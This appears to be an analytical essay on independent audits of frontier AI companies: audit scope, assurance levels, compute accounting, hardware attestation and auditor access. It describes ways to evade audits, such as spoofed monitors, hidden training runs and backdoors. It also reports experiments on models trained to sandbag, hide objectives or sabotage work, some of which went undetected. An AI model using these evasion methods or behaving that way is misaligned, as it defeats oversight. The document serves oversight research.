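One lens, *models and systems*, covers every model and the filters, standing instructions and login checks around it. The auditor should ask about models still in development, smaller and cheaper models, versions that use more computing power on each answer, and versions for particular customers. In the example, a complete list would include the engineers' variant, so the auditor could test it as well as the chatbot.

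An audit covers *computing hardware* because no model can run without it. The auditor wants to know how much hardware the company has, how well that hardware is protected and what it is used for. If the company's list of models accounted for only 80% of its computing power, the auditor could ask about the remaining 20%. That 20% might be running a model variant missing from the list, or it might have a harmless use. But a company that can't account for its computing power may not fully understand what it is doing, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

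The *governance* lens covers who approves a release, who responds to an incident, and whether staff cut corners. In the example, the auditor would ask who had approved the variant, and might learn from interviews that no approval was required. Understanding governance also helps the auditor judge how far to trust other evidence. A risk assessment deserves more scepticism if it was written by a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

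### Whether the scope neglects everyday harms

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, who runs the digital rights group's AI governance work, and two co-authors also note that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk, which may leave out harms to civil rights and liberties.

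Proposals from two AI companies are good evidence for this description of the industry. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists "severe-risk evaluations" among the blueprint's most important requirements. Anthropic's proposed federal bill has a narrower trigger. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of doing $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would determine whether these conditions were met. As Truthout describes it, the bill would not stop them from studying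 discrimination, but it gives them no reason to.

The criticism applies much less to Brundage and colleagues. Their list includes fraud, intimate images, emotional dependence and self-harm, which hurt people individually. Their examples don't include discrimination, though they would presumably count it as unintended behaviour if a frontier model marked down job applicants with foreign names. But they put so much weight on large-scale and very significant harms that an auditor might pass over a bias that denied each applicant a single interview.

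Some civil rights harms do not fit any of the four categories. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) includes an essay on mass surveillance by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. An agency that uses AI for surveillance may be using it as the seller intended, so the harm is neither a malfunction nor misuse by the kind of malicious actor the categories cover. Branch (2025), in testimony to Congress for the consumer group Public Citizen, also named worsening inequality, abusive working conditions and damage to the environment. Most of these would count as structural risks.

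Other harms are out of scope because a different technology causes them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee distinguishes frontier models from automated decision systems, which are fairly simple tools that make predictions from historical data and can repeat the biases in it. An auditor at OpenAI will never see a tenant-scoring tool that a small software firm sells to landlords. California's legislators have dealt with the two technologies separately. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in 2025 they put testing requirements into a bill against discriminatory decisions and into other legislation against catastrophes.

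Brundage and colleagues likewise expect other assessments, specific to a sector or a use, to work alongside audits of developers. This division of labour makes sense if the other assessments work. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but Bogen and her co-authors say its scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. People harmed by biased software therefore can't count on another audit to catch what the frontier audit leaves out.

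There is also a case for adding discrimination to the frontier list, based on Brundage and colleagues' own reasoning. They concentrate on developers because one improvement reaches every product built on a model, and this applies to bias as much as to security. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* lists biased decisions alongside bioweapons and intimate images as risks for outsiders to assess. Brundage and colleagues expect the scope to change over time, and they think that people who prefer a different scope could still accept the rest of the framework. Adding discrimination would not change their proposals on access and independence.

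### Whether it is too much for one audit

One auditor may also be unable to cover all four categories of risk across a whole company. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR that evaluators add many sources of variation when they move from testing a model to testing a system and then several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. She was talking about tests, but an auditor who relies on them would face the same problem. Auditors also have no settled list of priorities to narrow the work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds "little agreement around key risks and how they might arise". The work would require people who understand pathogens, data centre security and emotional dependence, and few auditing firms could employ all of them.

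A narrower audit can address a clearer question. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a proposal for mandatory vetting of frontier models, centers on the question "Is this model safe to release?" An evaluator can ask this while the answer might still change the company's decision. Third Way also wants continuous oversight, but an audit limited to that question would miss the engineers' variant in the example, because the company never meant to release it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a different compromise, in which assessors follow an AI system through all its stages and examine the process as well as the outcomes. They would learn far more about the chatbot than a tester with a list of prompts, but they would find the variant only if somebody had chosen it for assessment.

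Brundage and colleagues reply that a single audit may be narrow if the audits together cover all three lenses. One firm might examine how the company protects its model weights and another how it decides on releases. Each would relate its conclusions to the whole company, and a lead auditor could bring in subcontractors for skills it lacked.

This deals with the workload, but someone then has to check that the coverage is complete. In its account of outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum says that developers may combine several kinds of assessment to achieve comprehensive coverage. A developer that chooses the combination could leave out the area where it expects bad results. An honest developer could also leave a gap, because separate audits can miss risks that arise from how the parts work together. In the example, one firm could pass the chatbot, a second the servers and a third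 the written release policy, and all three could be right about what they examined even though no one had examined an unguarded model with access to the servers.

Brundage and colleagues call for research on an "organizational safety and security case", a single structured argument that would combine evidence from all parts of a company to show its overall risk. Until such a method exists, the lead auditor has to combine the findings by judgement, and can do that only if each of the narrower reports lists what its auditors did not examine.

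## The four AI Assurance Levels

A lead auditor who combines several narrow findings by judgement should also tell readers how far to trust that judgement. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. A level measures how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether the conclusion is good or bad for the company. For example, one auditor might report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, while another reports with limited assurance that a rival's look adequate. A customer who mistook the levels for safety ratings would prefer the company with the very poor safeguards.

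The paper's sample conclusions are all favourable to the company, which makes this mistake easier to make. The paper explains that auditors and companies work together, so a company can fix a problem before the report comes out.

The scale builds on the distinction in financial auditing between *limited* and *reasonable* assurance. Accountants giving limited assurance usually say that they saw nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. When they give reasonable assurance, they state with high but not absolute confidence that the accounts are right. In the paper's examples, an AAL-1 auditor likewise finds no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, while an AAL-2 auditor confirms that the company followed its own rules for a release. AAL-4 is called "very high assurance", a term with no settled meaning in auditing. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control,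 where each side has to allow for the other cheating.

The table condenses the authors' description of the levels. The access in each column is in addition to that in the columns before it. The dates are forecasts made in January 2026, and the authors call their cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
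| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box queries to several versions; a few confidential documents about one system | Gray-box access; internal safety documents; samples of logs; staff interviews | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Tamper-evident logs; inspections of buildings at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; matching the tested model to the released one | Automated monitoring of models and computing power; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation; destructive tests on sample chips; rewards for whistleblowers |
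| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken policies in the areas sampled | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or chips; collusion between several parties | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography |
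| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement |
| Cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

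### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer says that it released the same system it tested, and that the system's safeguards were on. An auditor could examine this claim at any of the four levels.

At AAL-1, the company gives the auditor access to a version that it identifies as the released one. The auditor sends the same dangerous requests with the filter on and then off to learn what the filter blocks. The auditor has little more than the company's written statement as evidence that customers get the same version. After three weeks, the auditor can report that this version behaved as the company described and that the filter stopped most of the attacks, but not whether customers are using this version. The conclusion also goes out of date quickly, because the company may change the system a week later.

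At AAL-2, the auditor checks samples of evidence instead of taking most of the company's claims on trust. The auditor still reads the company's documents, but mainly to decide where to look, and bases the conclusion on evidence gathered directly over several months. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests to see whether the results match, and reads the release records to see whether anyone waived a rule. To check whether customers get the tested model, the auditor compares the statistical signatures of the tested model and the public product, for example by sending each the same prompt a thousand times. If the tested model begins its answer with a particular word 30% of the time and the public product 45% of the time, they probably differ.

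The part of the claim about safeguards is harder to check from outside. Brundage and colleagues found little research on whether testers can reliably detect changes to a system's filters or standing instructions. The auditor could instead look at a sample of the company's logs. If the filter was off for a share *q* of conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains none of them is

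(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the filter were off for 1% of conversations, a sample of 100 would miss the problem 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss it 5% of the time. These figures hold only if the sample is random. A company that chose which logs to hand over could leave out the bad ones, and a larger sample wouldn't help. AAL-2 auditors assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They could report that the product matched the tested model when they checked, and that the filter was on in the conversations they sampled.

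At AAL-3 everything the company does is in scope by default, so the auditor no longer depends on samples. The auditor can take a *hash* of the tested model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change at all, and compare it with the hash of the weights on the servers that answer customers. Automated monitoring reports any change to the filter. If a change is large enough, the certification automatically lapses or drops to a lower grade until someone has reviewed the change. The auditor would also find other versions of the model, such as the unguarded variant for engineers in the earlier example. The auditor could then report that the company has served the tested model with its filter on since the release date, and list every exception.

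This still depends on the monitoring equipment. A dishonest developer might tamper with the monitor so that it reported the hash of the approved model while the servers ran another one. Volkswagen similarly fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a conversation published by Lawfare, discussed the risk of similar deception in AI evaluations as the "Volkswagen problem". AAL-3 auditors assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would therefore not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

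At AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company will cheat if it can. The evidence has to come from equipment that the company can't secretly alter, and separate teams attack that equipment to check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how chips could issue receipts for the work they do. An auditor could use these receipts to verify that the model answering customers had passed its evaluation and that particular safeguards were running. Inspectors would also arrive unannounced and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. If this worked, the auditor could confirm the company's claim to a reader who didn't trust the company or its staff.

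### Which companies need which level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They don't say which companies should eventually reach AAL-3 or AAL-4. In general, they consider a higher level justified when a mistaken audit would do more harm or when the company has a strong incentive to cut corners. They think AAL-4 may become necessary for an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards, and perhaps for domestic regulation if AI becomes dangerous enough.

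The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes AAL-1, the minimum level, as roughly the state of practice in January 2026. It would mainly affect developers that don't allow outside testing. Companies that already invite outside testers would need to do little more to meet AAL-1, but AAL-2 would be a real change for them.

The estimate of several million dollars a year covers both top levels and looks low for AAL-4, which requires several teams with no shared dependencies, round-the-clock monitoring and inspectors who destroy hardware. The teams would also be hard to staff because only a few hundred people test frontier AI full-time. Automation could reduce the cost, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for their tests.

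The forecast date for AAL-2 has now arrived. The forecast depended on ways to protect companies' intellectual property and on standard methods. Standard methods still seemed to be lacking in September 2026, when six AI companies signed the White House accord. According to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord doesn't set detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

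The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are harder to judge because the authors call them uncertain and conditional on large investments starting soon. They also think companies can try parts of AAL-3 with existing methods, such as intensive vetting of the auditors, though not all of these methods would scale. A pilot in early 2027 therefore seems possible, but a routine service by then seems unlikely. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

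### Proving that nothing is missing

An auditor can check a document that the company hands over, but it is much harder to establish that the company has no other relevant documents, models or servers. Brundage and colleagues call this *completeness*, and an auditor who can't establish it can't rule out fraud. It is especially difficult to establish because small actions matter. Someone can turn off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and either act could make a favourable report worthless.

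Some of the remedies need no new technology. A large reward would give employees a reason to report hidden models. Auditors could also work inside the company, as US regulators do at the most important banks and at nuclear power plants. These methods make concealment riskier, but a small group of loyal employees could still keep a model secret.

*Compute accounting* addresses a narrower problem. It tracks how a company uses its computing power, to find out whether enough is left over for a large undisclosed project. An auditor can't simply look at a chip and see that it is training a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that training and other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic operations, so they look much alike at the level of the chip. The auditor instead tries to show that most of the chips' time went on permitted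 work. If *C* is the total chip time available, *V* is the time verified as harmless, and *T* is the least time that a forbidden training run would take, the auditor can rule out such a run when

*C* − *V* < *T*.

For example, a company with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If the auditor verifies 285,000 of them, 15,000 remain unverified. A run that needed 50,000 chip-days could not have taken place on those chips that month.

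This assumes that the verified work really used all the time attributed to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A company could claim more repetition than it needed and use the extra time for secret work. Hiding 20% of the verified time this way would free 57,000 chip-days, more than enough for the forbidden run. One answer is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group that can't exchange data quickly with the others can't take part in a larger training run, even if some of its time is unaccounted for.

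The auditor also has to check that the declared work is genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses repeating parts of the work and comparing the results. A company that faked its records would have to make them pass this check, and if the compute accounting is sound, it would have no more computing power for the forgery than the declared job would have used. Forgery is harder still because a model's performance during training should follow a *scaling law*, the known mathematical relationship between performance and computing power, and carelessly faked records would depart from it.

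Compute accounting is much better at ruling out large projects than small ones. If removing a model's safeguards by further training took only 100 chip-days, the auditor in the same example would have to verify more than 99.96% of all chip time to rule it out. Switching off a filter takes almost no computing power, so compute accounting wouldn't reveal it. At AAL-4 the auditor is supposed to catch even versions with their safeguards removed, so the auditor needs evidence about what each chip is running.

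### Hardware attestation

Such evidence could come from *hardware attestation*, in which a chip produces a signed report about the software it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into each chip. At startup, the chip checks that its basic software carries a valid signature. It can then send a report, which a protected part of the computer's main processor verifies. A company that altered the software would need to forge the signature or break into the chip.

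Cloud providers already sell this technology to protect customers who share the same machines. Auditing a developer at AAL-4 is harder because the organisation under suspicion physically possesses the chips and may have a government's help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the gap between commercial attestation and a version that can resist a hostile state "remains substantial but is narrowing".

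Attestation is also needed because nobody can verify a model's history by repeating its training. A hash can show that two copies of a finished model are identical. But training includes random variation, so an auditor who repeated it would get different weights and a different hash even if the company had been honest. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that outsiders have to trust the person or system that vouches for the training run. An attacker who took over that system could produce valid certificates for a model that someone had tampered with during training.

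The same paper proposes reducing this problem by using hashes to check steps that give the same result every time, such as preparing the data or compressing the finished model, and keeping attestation for the training itself. Auditors might also measure how much honest runs vary and check whether a repeated run falls within that range. But the paper, from April 2026, says that neither this method nor hardware-rooted attestation yet exists at the scale of frontier training runs. This affects AAL-3 as well as AAL-4, because AAL-3 already requires records that prove how a company trained its models.

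Even a complete and truthful record is only correct for the moment it describes. The top two levels therefore need monitoring that catches changes as they happen without exposing the company's secrets. A *data diode*, a device that lets information out of a data centre but not in, could continuously signal to auditors that the servers were still running the approved model, without giving anyone a way to send commands to the servers. Brundage and colleagues also see promise in *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. These proofs take too much computing power to be practical at scale, so Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for research and for independent teams to try to fool the resulting tools.

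They also raise the possibility that an AI system might itself deceive the auditors. In January 2026, they thought AI systems would be unable to plan very sophisticated deception for at least a few more months. Those months have passed, and an auditor now designing an AAL-3 pilot would be wise to consider that the AI system, as well as people, might tamper with the evidence.

### Other scales and doubts about this one

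The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) instead groups outside assessments by function, such as confirming a developer's own evaluations. It says that the right mix depends partly on how close a model is to a dangerous capability and on what expertise the developer has in-house. Grouping by function helps a developer decide which kind of assessor to hire, but it is less useful to someone reading the results, because it doesn't distinguish a careful confirmation from a careless one.

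*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* offers a "maturity matrix" that, according to the security blog RockCyber, grades a developer's process and its results against best practice at every stage. The matrix could be used alongside the AALs, since a reader would want to know both how well the company did and how good the auditor's grounds are for saying so. RockCyber also suggests that customers use the AALs to grade the evidence AI vendors give them, judging it by independence and depth of access instead of page count.

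Some auditors doubt that the field needs an entirely new system. The audit firm BABL AI argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that existing professional standards provide ethics rules, independence requirements and a visible method. It concedes that the standards are not a perfect match, and it may gain if clients accept its view. The argument is strongest for the lower levels, which resemble limited and reasonable assurance. Accounting standards are much less useful for proving that a company isn't hiding a training run.

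The term and its abbreviation, AAL, can also cause confusion. Brundage and colleagues discovered late in their work that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning. Security specialists also use AAL for Authenticator Assurance Level, a grade for login methods.

Each level combines duration, access, independence and scope, which don't always rise together. An auditor might have white-box access to one model for three weeks, or might interview staff for a year without seeing any weights, and it isn't obvious which level either engagement deserves. The paper describes the levels as preliminary sketches and calls for policy research to specify them more rigorously. Until then, an auditor with a mixed engagement would do better to report each element separately than to claim the level its best element suggests.

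The levels mostly concern whether the auditor has the true facts about a company, which may not be enough to judge the danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. An AAL-4 auditor could be almost certain that customers get the tested model with its filter on and still not know how that model will behave in a situation nobody tried. Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this by counting unknown weaknesses in methods for making AI behave as intended among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. An audit report at a high assurance level would need to state separately how confident the auditor is that the company told the truth and that its system is safe.

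No published audit seems to have declared its own level yet. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report came out about three months before the scale, and its AAL-1 label comes from Brundage and colleagues. After the White House accord, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, who will have access to source code, training data and staff, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions no assurance level. Readers have to infer the level from what a report discloses about the auditors' time, access and assumptions.

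## What auditors need to see, and how it is kept secure

An auditor's access limits what the auditor can conclude. An auditor needs to test a chatbot to find out whether it helps people write malware, and needs to read the approval records to find out who approved its release. Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy the auditor and secure enough to reassure the company.

### What each kind of access can answer

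Suppose the imaginary company's system card says that its new model, which is good at programming, gives attackers no serious help with breaking into networks. An auditor would start with *sampling*, or black-box querying. Brundage and colleagues say that any audit needs at least sampling through an API, which lets the auditor's software send prompts automatically.

If the product refuses a request, the auditor can repeat it with a helpful-only variant. Even that variant can fail a hacking exercise for reasons other than lack of ability. Its *chain of thought*, or written reasoning, might show that it misread the instructions, that a software fault cut it off, or that it decided to fail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that this reasoning helps to distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance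 from the limits of a model's ability. It is evidence but not proof, because it may not match the process that produced the answer.

Auditors can use *fine-tuning*, or further training on examples they choose, to test what the model could do after someone modified it. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves, or when the weights are public or might be stolen.

Models also assign every possible next word a score, called a *logit*, which can be converted into a probability. An auditor who can see these probabilities may learn from one query that the model had a 2% chance of starting its answer with a particular word. Estimating that figure to within one percentage point by sampling would take about 750 answers.

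With the activations and weights, auditors can look for differences between what a model outputs and what happens inside it. They can use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to accompany a lie. They can also change the activations and see whether hidden behaviour appears. To find successful attacks faster than by guessing, they can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output.

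Auditors cannot answer some questions by examining the model alone. Training records could show that the training data included the exercises in a test, so that a high score reflected memorization. If the company says it removed dangerous material from its training data, the records might include an estimate of how much remained. Compute logs help auditors look for models that the company hasn't declared.

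Decision records include meeting minutes, incident reports, approval emails and messages in which staff raised concerns. If the safety team reported a failed test on Monday and the company released the model on Wednesday, an auditor might learn this from the emails but could not learn it by testing the model.

Interviews help an auditor find out whether people follow the written policy. An engineer might say that everyone skips a form because getting it signed takes two days. But people forget things and protect their colleagues, so interviews are most useful when the auditor can compare them with the records. Brundage and colleagues also list casual conversations, attendance at meetings, and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish. Watching an engineer ask for permission to turn off a filter may be more informative than asking a manager how the procedure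 works.

### Why "black-box" and "gray-box" are poor descriptions

The usual labels for access, such as black-box and gray-box, do not have fixed meanings. Brundage and colleagues list chain-of-thought and logits alongside black-box access in their description of AAL-1, but put chain-of-thought and output probabilities under gray-box access in an appendix. Charnock and colleagues classify the same material in a third way.

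| What the auditor gets | Brundage and colleagues on AAL-1 | Brundage and colleagues' appendix | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Black-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
| Logits or output probabilities | Black-box | Gray-box | Gray-box |
| Helpful-only model | Not named | Outside-the-box | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Not named | Outside-the-box | Gray-box |

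A company that shared only its model's written reasoning could therefore advertise "gray-box access", while one that shared the same reasoning and a helpful-only model might call its access "black-box". An audit report should specify what the auditors saw. For example, it might say that they collected 4,000 answers with full reasoning from two versions of the model, one of them helpful-only, and read two internal documents, but did not see output probabilities or interview any staff.

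### What sampling alone proves

Suppose an auditor sends 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. The formula for a sample of logs applies here too, with *p* as the model's true failure rate and *n* as the number of independent trials. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the chance of seeing no failures 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

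If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1% of such requests. A single failure would raise that bound to about 1.6%. If customers sent a million such requests, a 1% failure rate would still mean 10,000 harmful answers. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

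The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the auditor drew them at random from a defined kind of request. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one independent trial than to 300. The bound also applies only to the configuration tested, including the model version, filters, standing instructions and tools. A bound from a test in English without tools does not cover requests in Swahili, or the same model when it can run programs.

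The average failure rate matters less against attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can keep using it. A *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, is even harder to find by sampling. If the trigger were a random eight-letter code, there would be about 209 billion possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million would have roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it.

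Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), two years before the proposal for frontier AI auditing. Citing them, Charnock and colleagues write that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors and jailbreaks.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to sampling. It argues that black-box access should be the required minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice, but this holds only if customers get the system that the auditor tested and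 it behaves the same way outside testing.

### Experiments on whether deeper access changes the findings

Researchers have tested the value of access with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. In an influential 2025 game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, but the team with only API access did not.

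This is weak evidence for giving auditors deeper access. Only one team was limited to the API, and it might have failed even with more access. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did.

A harder auditing game at the end of 2025 gave much less reason for confidence in any method. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied *sandbagging*, in which models hide their abilities during tests. The team from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

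The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. They were then given another 80 person-hours and allowed to train the models on up to 16 correct examples. With this extra time and access, they classified two models correctly, which was still worse than chance.

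When the auditors were allowed to train the models, they found abilities that prompting had missed. A single correct example was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagger. It also improved some of the harmless models, so the auditors couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. This matters less to someone who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, because training brings out the ability whether or not the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues caution that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

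Auditing games with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of one open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the behaviour.

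With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, then had the tested model continue them as raw text, without the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

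The agent often used its tools badly, which may explain part of this. In two thirds of the runs where it had the unassisted version of the raw text continuation tool, it never tried it. A skilled person might get more out of the internal tools than the agent did. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that white-box access always beats black-box access. It also shows that black-box access varies a great deal. A company that gave its auditors only an ordinary chat window would be withholding raw text continuation, the most successful tool in the experiment.

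Goyal and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly in November 2026. They trained small neural networks on three auditing tasks and varied how much of the target model each could see, how many queries it received and how large it was. They scored two of the tasks by the probability that the network rated a randomly chosen bad response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

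The most valuable resource depended on the task:

- *Bias.* The network had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger networks. This makes sense, because the difference is a property of the classifier's outputs.
- *Faked answers.* The developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input. A network that saw only yes-or-no outputs scored 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score and the internal layers raised the average by about 0.19.
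- *Lies.* The network had to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Seeing one internal layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers the score was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 that the network reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer it was 0.98.

The lie detectors performed much worse on kinds of lies not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The training lies came from models instructed to deceive, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise the instructions. Real auditors don't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so they should treat an alarm from such a detector as a lead to follow up. The bias and faking tasks used very small classifiers with five inputs, so their exact figures are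 unlikely to carry over to frontier models.

Knowledge of how a company uses its models can matter as much as access to their internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested its own audit on two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company's work. A researcher using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and did not show up in the averages, so an outside auditor who received only a summary would probably have missed them.

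The saboteur models did most of their damage on Anthropic's internal coding work and behaved fairly normally elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that these models would be hard to distinguish from harmless ones without data from the relevant kinds of use. An external auditor testing such a model would therefore want samples of the company's real internal tasks, which customers cannot see. These saboteurs did not try to hide, so one that did might well have gone undetected.

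Based on these results, an auditor should ask for full control over how the model is prompted, permission to fine-tune it, whole transcripts, and examples of how the company uses the model, rather than for "white-box access" in general. Activations are worth adding when the audit has to consider deception, though current evidence suggests that activations from even one internal layer may provide most of the benefit.

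### Protecting the company's secrets and the auditor's tests

*Structured access* lets an auditor analyse a model while the company keeps the weights on its own servers. The auditor submits analyses through an interface that returns only the results. To share documents securely, the company can lend auditors monitored laptops or have them work in its offices. Charnock and colleagues also list accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, reading rooms, escorts, and access limited to what each person's role requires.

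Auditors could handle more sensitive material the way companies do in mergers. A company buying a competitor may want to see its price list before agreeing to the deal, but if the deal collapsed, the buyer's sales staff could be left knowing a rival's prices, which they should never have seen. The companies therefore set up a *clean room*, an isolated workspace, and a *clean team*, whose members can read the list but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict. In an AI audit, two people might read the plan for protecting the model's weights and tell their colleagues only whether it met the standard.

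A company can also divide its secrets into compartments so that no single auditor sees them all. This limits the damage from a leak, but it can leave the same gaps as a set of separate narrow audits, so at least the lead auditor needs to see across the compartments.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could help auditors review millions of user conversations, for example. But the auditor would have to test the summariser, especially if it ran on one of the audited company's own models.

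Auditors need to keep their test questions secret from the company, which could otherwise train its next model on them and make a good score mean little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests, and a promise from the company not to view, keep or train on the test material without the auditor's consent. They report that companies often decline to promise not to train on it. As a partial check, auditors can put distinctive strings of text, known as *canaries*, into the material. If a later model can reproduce a canary, its training data probably included the test. In biology, the questions and answers may be dangerous, so the auditor also has to guard against leaks.

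A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a computer system in which software can process data without showing it to the machine's operator. It could protect both sides of an audit. The company puts in its model, the auditor puts in the tests, and neither sees the other's material. Only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, which develops the privacy software PySyft, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues say the trials have so far used only small systems that were not in production.

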